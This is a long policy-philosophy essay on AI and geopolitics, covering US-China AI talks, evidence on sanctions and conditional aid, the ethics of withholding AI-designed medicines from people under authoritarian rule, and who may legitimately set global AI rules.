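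The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI". In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

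In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. Nine days later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only "major" operations, which might not include a single drone choosing a target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

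These talks are some evidence that exclusion and cooperation can coexist. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting went ahead. But so far neither country has given up anything valuable. A joint slowdown would require each to let the other check its data centres, which needs much more trust than a hotline does. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip restrictions to test the improvement in relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

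Anthropic expects talks to succeed most easily when the United States is far ahead. The history of nuclear weapons gives little support for this. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. Two cases can't settle the matter, and AI is harder to count than missiles. But a weaker country may reasonably suspect that an agreement would make its weakness permanent.

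Some cooperation needs neither trust nor equality. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have threatened Americans too. States could share methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason, as long as the methods don't also make the rival's models much more capable. That condition may rule out many methods, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to an army.

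### Do sanctions make countries more democratic?

The entente strategy also aims to spread democracy. Its closest precedents are economic sanctions, conditional aid, and membership of organisations such as the European Union.

Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 cases of sanctions in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) and judged about a third at least partly successful. The share was similar, 31%, among the 80 attempts to change a government or promote democracy. Others think this is far too generous. In 1997, Robert Pape rejected 35 of the 40 successes he reviewed from an earlier edition, often because force, not sanctions, had decided the outcome.

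In *Coercive or Corrosive* (2010), Dursun Peksen and A. Cooper Drury compared countries year by year from 1972 to 2000 and found that sanctions reduced democracy, both immediately and over the longer term. Broad sanctions did more damage than limited ones. They argue that a ruler usually controls whatever is scarce, so he can give it to his supporters, let his opponents bear the shortage, and treat anyone who complains as an ally of the foreign enemy.

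However, governments tend to impose sanctions on countries where conditions are already getting worse, which could make sanctions look more harmful than they are. In *Precision-Guided or Blunt?* (2020), Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier tried to correct for this by modelling which countries the United States chooses to sanction, and found no harmful effect on political and civil rights. This finding weakens the case against sanctions but doesn't show that they promote democracy.

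The most encouraging study is *Are Democratic Sanctions Really Counterproductive?* (2015), by Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman. They looked at sanctions by the United States, the European Union and the United Nations between 1990 and 2010, and separated those that explicitly aimed at democracy from the rest. Sanctions in general had no clear benefit, but authoritarian states under sanctions with a democratic aim became more democratic on average, and their leaders or regimes were more likely to fall. One possible reason is that the target knows what it has to do to end the sanctions.

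In another article, the same two researchers found that Western governments are most likely to impose such sanctions after a coup and prefer poor, unstable targets. Some of these countries might have returned to elections anyway. China is neither poor nor unstable, and its rulers have survived decades of Western arms embargoes. The chip controls of October 2022 also lack an explicit democratic aim and don't promise China any chips in return for holding free elections.

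### Do conditional rewards work better?

The evidence for rewards is better. In *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (2017), Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov tested the effect of aid using the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which rotates between member states. A country tends to get more aid when its former coloniser holds the presidency while the EU draws up its budget. The rotation doesn't depend on how the former colony governs itself, so the extra aid is assigned almost at random. That aid improved human rights and democracy, probably because of the conditions attached to it, but the improvement faded after the aid declined.

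The recipient must also have no easy alternative. Thad Dunning (2004) studied 48 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997 and found a small positive link between Western aid and democracy only after 1986, as the Cold War ended. Before then, rulers who disliked Western conditions could turn to the Soviet Union, so Western governments hesitated to cut them off.

Membership of the European Union is the most successful reward for democratic reform. Frank Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz (2008) compared 36 of the EU's neighbours in eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean from 1988 to 2004. Countries became considerably more democratic when the EU offered membership in return for political reform. Lesser offers, such as partnership and cooperation, had no reliable effect. In 1997, for example, the EU refused to begin membership negotiations with Slovakia because of the conduct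 of Vladimír Mečiar's government. Voters replaced that government the next year, and Slovakia joined in 2004.

The entente could in principle offer a reward about as large as EU membership. If AI cured most diseases and multiplied economic growth, access to it might be worth even more. The EU granted its main reward when Hungary joined, and Hungary then became steadily less democratic. The entente could avoid that mistake by providing access to models year by year and stopping if a member broke its promises, although it couldn't take back a medicine once a country had learned to make it.

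But the entente lacks most of what made the EU's offer work. Many Slovaks wanted to join the EU and could vote out a government that stood in the way, whereas Chinese citizens can't vote out theirs. Mečiar risked losing an election, while the Chinese Communist Party would risk its hold on power, and no amount of economic growth is likely to compensate its leaders for that. The offer is also less believable because the United States has already sold advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia without asking for elections, so other rulers can reasonably expect similar terms.

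Dunning's result may be the most troubling for the entente. A government that rejects the entente's conditions can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was close to the best American models when it launched in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on one widely used index, at twice the price (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A ministry in Cairo or Astana that wants to automate its paperwork can probably make do with a model that is three months behind the frontier and comes with no conditions about elections. The entente's bargaining power therefore depends on a wide and lasting lead over Chinese models, or on benefits that China can't match, such as military protection.

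## May the benefits of AI be withheld from people who live under authoritarian governments?

It is hard to justify keeping a medicine from sick people because their government is authoritarian, but easier to justify keeping chips from that government, even if some patients lose out as a result. The fifth premise, that exclusion does not wrong the people it shuts out, is therefore plausible for inputs with military uses but false for medicines in all but extreme cases.

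Suppose an AI system owned by a coalition of democracies designs a cure for a cancer that kills 20,000 people a year in an authoritarian state of 40 million. The coalition has plenty of doses, each costs little to make, and the state could not copy the drug for about five years. In the simplest case, the drug has no other use, the government would give it to every patient, and its hold on power would not change. Any of four complications could make the decision harder:

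- The cure would strengthen the regime, because a healthier population is more productive and the government would take the credit.
- The AI system that designed the cure can also design weapons.
- The government would ration the cure by loyalty.
- Withholding the cure would probably force the government to reform.

The coalition could withhold the cure by declining to donate it or by forbidding its companies to sell it. Declining to donate is a failure to help, whereas a ban on sales stops willing buyers and sellers from trading and so needs a stronger justification. Export controls are bans, so the question here is whether the coalition may ban sales of the cure.

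### Why the patients have a claim

Patients under an authoritarian government did not choose their rulers and cannot remove them. Amodei writes that the people of China, whom he expects to suffer most from AI-enabled repression, "have no voice in the actions of their government". One might argue that voters in a democracy share the blame for a policy they supported, but this argument is weaker the less democratic a government is. So the lack of democracy that makes a state a target for exclusion also makes its people less responsible for what it does.

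Cosmopolitans hold that moral claims do not depend on nationality. In 1992 the philosopher Thomas Pogge divided this view into three parts: individual people ultimately matter, rather than states; every person matters equally; and every person matters to everyone, not only to their compatriots. If he is right, a person's country alone can't determine whether they should get a cure developed with AI. The country can still matter indirectly, for example if its officials would steal the doses.

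Charles Beitz reached a similar conclusion in 1979 by extending John Rawls's theory of justice to the whole world. Rawls had asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor in it. Beitz argued that they should not know their country either, because luck determines which countries have natural resources, and trade already ties countries into one economy. On this cosmopolitan view, someone who might turn out to be a cancer patient in the authoritarian state would have a strong reason to oppose the coalition's withholding the drug. But they might also turn out to be a political prisoner there, so they could accept withholding it if they were confident that this would end the dictatorship.

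A common objection is that governments owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners. That would justify treating the coalition's own patients first if doses were scarce, but not withholding spare doses.

The coalition may also owe part of its success to people elsewhere. Language models learn from text written worldwide, and medical researchers use samples and records from many countries. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), Wiaterek and Snoeij note that poorer countries have usually shared their genetic resources without getting the resulting products, including those for pandemics. If patients in the authoritarian state supplied some of the data behind the cure, a ban would be unfair as well as harmful.

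### The right to share in scientific progress

Everyone has a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits under Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights contains a similar right, and the Covenant, unlike the Declaration, is a treaty. China ratified the Covenant in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

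Both articles also protect inventors' interests, so a company may charge for the cure. The patients' own government has the main duty to provide it, although the Covenant also commits its members to international cooperation.

The UN committee that monitors the Covenant has addressed embargoes. In 1997 it said that people do not forfeit their basic economic and social rights when their leaders break international rules on peace and security. In 2000 it added that states should never restrict medicines or medical equipment as a form of political or economic pressure. Its interpretations carry authority but do not bind governments, and no court could order the coalition to export the drug. Still, they clearly count against withholding a cure to bring about elections. They offer much less guidance on chips, because the right to benefit from science does not entitle people to any particular machine.

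### Are the patients being used as leverage?

The philosopher Joy Gordon has made the best-known case against putting pressure on a government through its population. In *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"*, she notes that the UN Security Council imposed sanctions only twice between 1945 and 1990, but on eleven countries in the years after that. Her main example is Iraq in the 1990s, where Carnegie Council's *Joy Gordon on Iraq Sanctions* (2010) describes the sanctions as the strictest in history.

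In *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), Gordon compares sanctions to a siege, in which an army deliberately cuts off civilians' food to force a city to surrender. She argues that sanctions likewise fall hardest on the most vulnerable and least political people. She thinks they conflict both with the rules of just war, which protect civilians, and with Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as a means.

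One way to tell whether a policy uses people like this is to ask whether it would still work if they came to no harm. Suppose the coalition bans exports of a chemical because an army could turn it into nerve gas. The ban would work just as well if every patient who needed the chemical found another treatment. But if the coalition withholds a cure to force reform, it needs the patients to stay ill, because the pressure on the government comes from their suffering or from other people's anger about it. In moral philosophy, the doctrine of double effect similarly permits some harms as side effects that it forbids as means.

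In *More Ethical than Not* (1999), George Lopez replied that sanctions are not always unethical and go wrong when governments design them badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* describes governments' turn from broad to targeted sanctions after Iraq. Pattison's *The Morality of Sanctions* (2015) also defended sanctions against the charge that they intend harm and use the suffering of innocent people. Freezing a general's bank account, for example, does not depend on anyone going hungry. But these replies defend frozen accounts and arms embargoes much better than they defend withholding a cure, because the coalition can't aim a ban on a cancer drug at ministers, who can fly abroad for treatment.

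Pattison also compares sanctions with the alternatives. According to the University of Edinburgh (2018), his book *The Alternatives to War* is about how states can deal with governments that violate international norms while causing as little harm as possible to innocent people. If the only alternative to withholding the cure were an invasion that would kill 200,000 people, withholding it might be the lesser evil. But Pierce (1996), in *Just War Principles and Economic Sanctions*, argued that small military operations are sometimes preferable to sanctions because sanctions can do so much damage to civilians.

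The coalition would usually have more than those two options. Pattison told Ethics & International Affairs that he wanted to show how many measures exist besides sanctions and military intervention. A coalition that can freeze officials' assets, broadcast uncensored news and shelter dissidents would need to explain why it had first withheld the benefits of AI from cancer patients.

Iraq also shows that the harm can be hard to measure. A 1999 survey suggested that child mortality had more than doubled under the sanctions, and the claim that 500,000 children had died became famous. In 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli pointed out that later surveys had found no such increase, and concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the data. The sanctions still impoverished much of the country. A dictator has a motive to exaggerate such suffering and the governments imposing sanctions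 have a motive to play it down, so a coalition that withheld a cure could expect a similar dispute over how many people had died.

### Complicity and conditions

The main reason to refuse to deal with a dictator is that dealing with him can make outsiders partly responsible for what he does. Leif Wenar developed this argument in *Blood Oil* (2016). By long custom, whoever controls a territory by force may sell its oil, and foreign buyers become the legal owners. It is as if a gang could seize a petrol station and lawfully sell the petrol. Wenar argues that a country's resources belong to its people, who cannot authorise a sale if they are too frightened to object or are not allowed to know about it. He therefore wants democracies to stop buying oil from such rulers.

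Wenar's argument is strongest against paying dictators, because their governments can spend the money on police and weapons. It is much weaker against selling them medicine, since the money then leaves the country and the patients get the pills. A cheap cure could still help the police indirectly. If the government had been spending $200 million a year on treating the cancer, it could move most of that to the police. The coalition could ask it to keep the savings in the health budget. But if freeing up money were enough to make the coalition complicit, anyone who sold the country a flu vaccine would be complicit too.

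Cécile Fabre's *Economic Statecraft* (2018) defends some sanctions and some conditional aid. Fabre begins with human rights, which in her view include rights to the resources people need for a flourishing life and a right to trade across borders. Someone who would use what he buys to violate other people's rights has no right to buy it, and nobody has a right to sell it to him. Sanctions must also be necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to work. Fabre thinks wrongfully harming people is worse than wrongfully allowing harm, and governments are usually unsure what sanctions will do. She therefore prefers narrow sanctions against people who clearly contribute a lot to abuses.

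Christian Barry, reviewing the book for the journal *Mind*, doubts that this gives governments such a strong reason for caution. A government that does nothing while its companies trade with a brutal regime may also contribute to the abuse, because its own laws protect what they buy. This is a good reason to be less cautious about an oil embargo, but a weak one for withholding the cure, which nobody would use to hurt anyone.

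Fabre's account of aid fits the example better. Lisa Hecht (2020), in her review of *Economic Statecraft*, explains that for Fabre, the resources that rich people owe to those in need already belong to the recipients. Donors may still attach conditions to development aid, because it usually goes to a government, which Fabre regards as a trustee for its people. They may insist that the government use the aid to fulfil its people's rights, and may go around a government that won't. If donors and the people they want to help reasonably disagree about which policy would best fulfil those rights, Fabre wants the donors to defer.

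The coalition could therefore require the health ministry to treat patients regardless of their politics, publish where the doses go, and admit inspectors. These conditions help the cure reach the people who need it. A demand for free elections does so only if the coalition has no other way to stop the government from misusing the drug.

Supporters of withholding AI's benefits can still argue that the population would gain from freedom and might accept a sacrifice for it. In 1959 Albert Luthuli, the president of the African National Congress, supported a boycott of South Africa. He admitted that it would hurt black South Africans but said they were willing to accept this for a shorter struggle. His support carried weight because he led a large movement of the people who would suffer. Fabre similarly argues that conditions can strengthen vulnerable groups against an elite that falsely claims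 to speak for everyone. But in a country without free speech, it is hard to find out whether cancer patients would accept such a sacrifice. A healthy exile can reasonably call for an arms embargo, but she can't consent to a patient's death on the patient's behalf.

### Rawls on which governments to tolerate

Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, disappointed many cosmopolitans. His theory concerns how whole peoples should treat each other, and he did not extend his principles of economic justice to the world as Beitz had done. He also did not divide the world simply into democracies and the rest:

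| Kind of society | What defines it | How liberal and decent peoples should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal peoples | Constitutional democracy | As equals |
| Decent peoples | Peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult all groups, but are not liberal democracies | As equals, without pressure to become liberal |
| Benevolent absolutisms | Respect human rights but give people no meaningful political role | Respect their right to defend themselves |
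| Burdened societies | Lack the political traditions, skills or resources to govern themselves well | Help them until they can |
| Outlaw states | Wage aggressive war or violate human rights | Criticise them, perhaps deny them assistance, and use force only in self-defence or against grave abuses |

Rawls's example of a decent people is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan. One religion has a privileged position, but followers of other religions are free to worship. Its people have rights to life, subsistence, personal property and equal treatment under the law. Groups elect representatives whom the rulers must consult, and officials must answer dissenters respectfully. Such a country could be authoritarian if its people had no way to vote out their rulers.

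Rawls gives two main reasons to tolerate Kazanistan. Treating it with contempt would cause bitterness, and a country that feels respected may be more likely to reform by itself. He even thinks that liberal governments should not offer other countries subsidies to become more liberal. If he is right, the coalition Amodei proposed in October 2024 should not offer Kazanistan the cure in return for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy.

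Few real authoritarian states clearly meet this standard of decency. China doesn't, partly because of the mass detentions in Xinjiang. It would probably be an outlaw state under Rawls's definition, which includes governments that persecute minorities even if they threaten nobody abroad. He allows other countries to pressure such governments by firmly denying them "economic and other assistance", depending on the likely results.

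Rawls does not say whether this assistance includes medicine, but his rules for war suggest that medicine should not be withheld. He argues that the civilians of an outlaw state are not responsible for its wars, even if some of them support those wars enthusiastically, and that its opponents must respect their human rights as far as possible. He allows attacks on civilians only in a "supreme emergency", such as Britain's when it faced Nazi Germany alone, and even then not for a doubtful or marginal gain. It would be odd to protect civilians so strictly in wartime and then let 20,000 a year die of a curable cancer to put pressure on their rulers. The comparison isn't exact, because killing people is usually worse than failing to save them, but it suggests that Rawls would accept such a policy only in response to a threat on the scale of Nazism.

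Rawls's duty of assistance aims to help burdened societies govern themselves well, and it ends when they can, even if they are still poor. Rawls believed that a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture. He cited Amartya Sen's research on four famines, in which the main problem was that governments failed to distribute food, rather than a shortage of it. Under his theory, a poor, well-governed country that lacked the drug would therefore have only a weak claim to help. Cosmopolitans reasonably see this as a gap, because a patient there is just as ill as one in a badly governed country.

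Rawls does accept some conditions on assistance. For example, donors may insist that women have a proper say in decisions that affect their basic interests, because no religion or culture can justify violating women's human rights. Like Fabre's conditions, this one protects the people the assistance is meant to help.

Kok-Chor Tan objects that Rawls tolerates too much. Within a liberal country, Rawls asks the state to tolerate people with illiberal beliefs, but not to let them deny others equal rights. In *Toleration, Diversity, and Global Justice* (2000), Tan argues that Rawls drops this limit when dealing with other societies. This fails dissenters in decent societies, who may want the same freedoms that liberals have. But Tan thinks liberals can refuse to tolerate a government by criticising it publicly, without punishing it, so his objection is not a reason to keep medicine from the people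 of Kazanistan.

Yusheng Tan (2024) criticises Rawls from the opposite direction, in a paper funded by a research programme in China's Guangdong province. He argues that Rawls puts liberal peoples at the centre and treats everyone else as inferior. Even a decent government might feel it was being treated as inferior if a coalition offered cures for its people only after inspecting and approving the government's values.

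### If the cure would strengthen the regime

Almost anything that improves people's lives can make their government more secure. In 1959 Soviet officials began giving millions of people a polio vaccine made from strains supplied by the American virologist Albert Sabin. The results helped persuade American regulators to approve the vaccine, so American children benefited too. The Soviet government surely gained some prestige, but hardly anyone now thinks Sabin should have withheld the strains.

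Withholding the cure would weaken the government only by leaving people ill or angry, so it would use the patients as leverage. The case might be different if the regime benefited enormously from the cure, for example by exporting it to pay for a war. The coalition could prevent such exports by supplying only as many finished doses as the country's patients needed.

### If the government would ration it by loyalty

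Governments have used medical care for political ends. In 2019 Cuban doctors who had worked in Venezuela told the New York Times that officials had ordered them to use treatment to win votes for President Nicolás Maduro, and sometimes to refuse it to opposition supporters.

Suppose the authoritarian government would give the cure only to the 12,000 of the 20,000 patients it regards as loyal. Releasing the cure would save 12,000 people a year, while withholding it would treat all the patients equally but save none of them. But rationing by loyalty would also give the police a powerful new threat, since they could make a mother inform on her neighbours before they let her child have the drug.

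The coalition should therefore try to supply independent clinics, though the government might stop it. In March 2018 the World Health Organization said that Syrian officials had removed about 70% of the medical supplies from a convoy bound for a rebel-held area. If there were no way around the government, releasing the cure would usually still be better, because thousands of people would live. That changes if doses are scarce, because, as Hecht points out, when aid is scarce other people with an equal claim are waiting for it. The coalition could then send the doses to a country that would distribute them by need.

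### If withholding would probably bring reform

This is the hardest case, because withholding the cure might prevent more deaths than it causes. Suppose the government kills 5,000 people a year, and reform would prevent these killings for 20 years, saving 100,000 lives. The coalition plans to withhold the cure for two years, during which 40,000 patients would die. Counting only lives, the plan breaks even if it has a 40% chance of success. With a 70% chance, it would on average save 30,000 more lives than it lost. But only 31% of the comparable sanctions that Hufbauer and his colleagues studied were even partly successful. At that rate, the plan would on average lose 9,000 more lives than it saved.

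Someone who cares only about the number of lives should support the plan if its chance of success really is 70%. Gordon would reject it even then, because it works by making innocent people suffer. Her view is easier to accept because a coalition that wants a government to fall will probably overestimate its chance of success. The coalition may also find it hard to end the ban after two years, since that would mean admitting that 40,000 people had died for nothing.

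None of these writers discusses an AI-designed cure, so the table shows how their views would most naturally apply to one if the country is an outlaw state in Rawls's sense.

| View | Cure strengthens the regime | System has military uses | Government rations by loyalty | Withholding would probably bring reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beitz and Pogge | Release | Release the drug; weigh the system's dangers against its benefits | Release, around the government if possible | Unsettled, because prisoners count as much as patients |
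| UN committee on the Covenant | Release | Release the drug | Release, and object to the discrimination | Release |
| Gordon | Release | Release the drug; the system may be withheld if harm to patients is only a side effect | Release | Release |
| Wenar | Release, but don't buy the regime's oil | Release the drug, not the system | Release with safeguards | Release, and put pressure on the regime by refusing its oil |
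| Fabre | Release | Release the drug; withhold the system if there is strong evidence of danger | Release on condition of fair distribution | Withhold only if this is necessary, proportionate and likely to work |
| Pattison | Release, unless the alternatives are worse | Release the drug, and compare ways to control the system | Release in the way that harms the fewest innocent people | Withhold only if every alternative is worse |
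| Rawls | Probably release | Release the drug, not the system | Release on condition that officials respect human rights | Release, except perhaps in a supreme emergency |
| Kok-Chor Tan | Release, and criticise the regime | Release the drug, not the system | Release, and demand equal treatment | Probably release |

### Can a coalition deny chips without denying medicine?

The coalition can release the drug even if the system that designed it is dangerous, because the drug doesn't have the system's military uses. The decision is harder when patients need the system too, for example because doctors must adapt the drug to each person's tumour. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed how close drug design can be to weapon design. Their model searched for useful molecules and avoided toxic ones. When they changed it to seek toxic molecules instead,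 it proposed 40,000 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei suggested a way to separate civilian from military uses. American companies could rent large amounts of a model's time to people in China who wanted to develop a cancer drug or produce energy more efficiently, while blocking requests about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines. He supported this trade but thought that handing over a powerful model would transfer its civilian and military abilities together.

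His proposal would give patients most of what they need, though the screening would make mistakes. A request for a poison can look much like a request for a drug, and distillation would still be possible. Screening that is too strict can also lead to deaths. Medicines were formally exempt from the sanctions on Iraq, but in 2001 the United States blocked some childhood vaccines because it feared that Iraq could make weapons from the weakened germs in them. In *Cool War*, a 2002 article in Harper's Magazine, Gordon reported that European weapons experts thought this impossible. The United States lifted the block after journalists wrote about it.

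Exemptions can also fail unintentionally. American sanctions on Iran exempted medicines, but Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that many banks and companies refused to handle the payments because they feared penalties. Iranians with cancer, epilepsy and rare diseases then struggled to get imported drugs. A coalition that promised to share its cures would therefore have to ensure that banks, insurers and shipping companies felt safe to take part.

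A company that sells chips can't screen their uses in this way. Denying chips to an army will therefore sometimes lead to patients' deaths, because laboratories will also lose chips they might have used to find a treatment. This still differs from denying the cure, because the coalition's aim doesn't require any patient to suffer. If a Chinese team discovered a cancer drug with fewer chips, the military control would still serve its purpose. The coalition can also make up for much of the loss by providing medicines that the missing chips might have helped discover.

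An unintended harm can still be wrong. An army, for example, must try to spare civilians even if it doesn't want to kill them. A government that denies chips should therefore have good evidence of a serious military danger, exempt whatever it safely can and compensate the people who lose out. Without these steps, denying chips would differ from denying medicine mostly in intention, and that difference matters little to someone who dies for lack of treatment.

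Compensation has limits. Fabre believes that people have a right to the help they need to live as independently as possible, not just to receive things. A country that gets finished medicines but can't develop its own remains dependent on foreigners. Researchers in the coalition might also neglect diseases that are rare at home, such as nasopharyngeal cancer, which is far more common in southern China than in most of Europe or North America. Letting Chinese scientists rent access to the models would partly solve both problems, because they could choose what to study. But the coalition would have to offer this without political conditions, or it would again be using patients as leverage.

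Economic growth from AI falls somewhere between medicine and chips because it can pay for an army, as growth from ordinary trade can. Rawls saw no duty to make all countries equally rich, while Beitz thought global inequality was itself unjust. Neither view gives the coalition a reason to keep a country poor by denying it accounting software or better crop forecasts.

American policy so far has included little of this. The chip controls come with no offer of medicines or supervised access to models for Chinese patients and researchers. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes even Chinese-owned drug developers, the kind of customer Amodei wanted to rent a model to. The company's worry about legal pressure on such customers is reasonable, but it could address much of it by running a separate service for medical research, with checks on every user and on the designs that leave the system.

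## Who is entitled to set the rules for AI?

Elected governments have a better claim to set rules for AI than companies or dictators, but an election authorises a government to rule only its own country. The sixth premise, that democracies are entitled to set the rules, is therefore sound in its weak form, where they make rules for themselves and for countries that choose to join them. In its strong form, they would make rules for everyone, including the three-quarters of humanity who don't live in a democracy and so can't vote for any of the governments making them.

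### The case for elected governments

Legitimacy is the right to make rules that others have reason to accept. A country that controls the best chips can impose terms on every buyer, as any monopolist could, but that power does not by itself make it legitimate. Anthropic argues that it matters who has the right to make the rules for AI because those rules will help determine whose security AI protects and whose interests it serves.

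People have reason to accept a law they dislike if they had an equal vote on who made it, could argue against it in public, and may later elect someone who will repeal it. An authoritarian government offers none of this. It may be popular, but it can't show that it speaks for its people while it punishes people who say it doesn't. If China's delegates agreed to a treaty that allowed facial recognition at protests, nobody could tell whether the Chinese people would have agreed.

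The argument is strongest against AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's plan of September 2026 trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compared the plan's outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. An evaluator is in a weaker position if the company can dismiss them, and they may also hope for a much better-paid job there. The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argued in 2024 that technology companies can make AI governance more transparent and accountable, but lack the kind of authority that would make it democratic.

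The argument against authoritarian governments shows that the Chinese government represents the Chinese people poorly, but not that the American government would represent them better. Excluding China from setting the rules would leave its people with no representative. How much they would lose depends on the issue. The Communist Party and its subjects want much the same thing on AI-designed diseases, so its delegates would probably represent them tolerably well, but on surveillance the party's interests conflict with those of anyone it might want to watch.

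### What share of humanity would make the rules?

A voter in Ohio can punish the American government for a bad AI policy, but a teacher in Ghana can't, even though she also lives in a democracy. The table uses UN population estimates for 2025 to show how few people live under the governments in various groups, let alone can vote for them.

| Group | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.35 billion | 4% |
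| United States and its 18 partners in the Diffusion Framework | 1.0 billion | 12% |
| All 87 democracies on V-Dem's count | 2.1 billion | 26% |
| The 26 member countries of Pax Silica | 2.5 billion | 30% |

The 19 countries at the centre of the Diffusion Framework contain 12% of the world's population and less than half of the people who live in democracies. The 12% figure overstates how many people were represented in setting the rules, because the United States wrote the framework alone and the 18 partners had no vote on it.

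It is largely true that no procedure could obtain the agreement of people outside the democracies, because most of them can't vote for anyone. But this implies that nobody has the authority to rule them, not that foreign democracies do. As a defence of the framework, it also ignores people in the 68 democracies that the framework left out.

People are sometimes justified in acting without authority. A stranger may pull a child out of the road without asking the parents, but may not then choose the child's school. Similarly, a few democracies could justifiably stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make a deadly virus, even if the rest of the world had no part in the decision. That wouldn't entitle them to decide what AI systems everywhere should say about religion or politics.

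Who is entitled to set the rules also depends on what counts as making rules for others. A country that refuses to sell its own chips needs reasons, but it doesn't need the buyer's vote, because it isn't ruling the buyer. American controls also cover some products that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, which is much closer to ruling foreigners. A factory in Taiwan, for example, may have to obey a regulation written in Washington.

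### Should everyone affected have a say?

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle, and it seems to apply well to AI. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that rich countries are building AI while poorer ones may suffer its worst effects. For example, a company that pays people in a poorer country to answer customers' calls may bring that work home and automate it. Poorer countries are also more likely to have armed conflicts that AI could make deadlier, and weak institutions that a would-be dictator could overcome.

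Taken literally, the principle gives too many people a vote. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who all want to marry the same woman. Her choice may greatly affect their lives, but they have no right to vote on it. Some decisions belong to one person or group, however much others care about the result. Defenders of export controls can argue that a country's choice of customers is one of them.

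It is also hard to determine from the principle who should get a vote, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the only consistent solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision, but someone would still have to measure the stakes. An American company with billions of dollars invested and a Bangladeshi worker who may lose her only income would surely disagree about whose stake is larger.

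A narrower version gives a say only to people whom a rule binds. In 2008 the philosopher Arash Abizadeh used it to argue that a state owes foreigners a say in its border laws, since it uses force against them as well as against its own citizens. Applied to chips, this version would give a say to the Taiwanese factory, which must obey American rules, but not to a cancer patient in Shanghai who is harmed by them. That seems backwards if what matters is how badly a decision can hurt someone.

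A more modest version, which avoids most of these difficulties, holds that people whom a rule could seriously harm are owed a hearing, reasons and some way to challenge it, even if they don't get a vote. American courts hear from people who aren't voters, and regulators often invite foreign companies to comment. Under this version, a democracy may make the final decision about its own exports, but it may not design rules for the whole world and only then invite other countries to sign.

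### What would make a global institution legitimate?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane looked for a standard that bodies such as the World Trade Organization could meet without worldwide elections. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), they reject the idea that it is enough for states to consent. Many governments don't represent their people, and a weak state may consent only because it can't afford to stay out. They propose several conditions instead:

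- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It doesn't persistently violate the most basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide.
- It follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it has declared.
- It gives outsiders enough information to judge it, and it can change its goals and methods in response to criticism.

Democracies have a special role because their citizens can object to an international institution through their own governments. But Buchanan and Keohane don't think democratic consent is enough, because voters have little control over distant officials and elected governments tend to neglect foreigners. They therefore want journalists, researchers and campaigning organisations to examine what the institution does, whether or not they come from its member states.

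They had given democracies an even larger role in a 2004 article on preventive war. Under their proposal, if the UN Security Council refused to authorise an attack meant to prevent a grave danger, a government could take its case to a coalition of democracies. It would have to present its evidence beforehand, let an impartial body investigate afterwards and face penalties if its claims proved false. In 2011 they suggested that the elected government of a fragile democracy could sign an agreement authorising countries of its choice to intervene if someone overthrew it by force.

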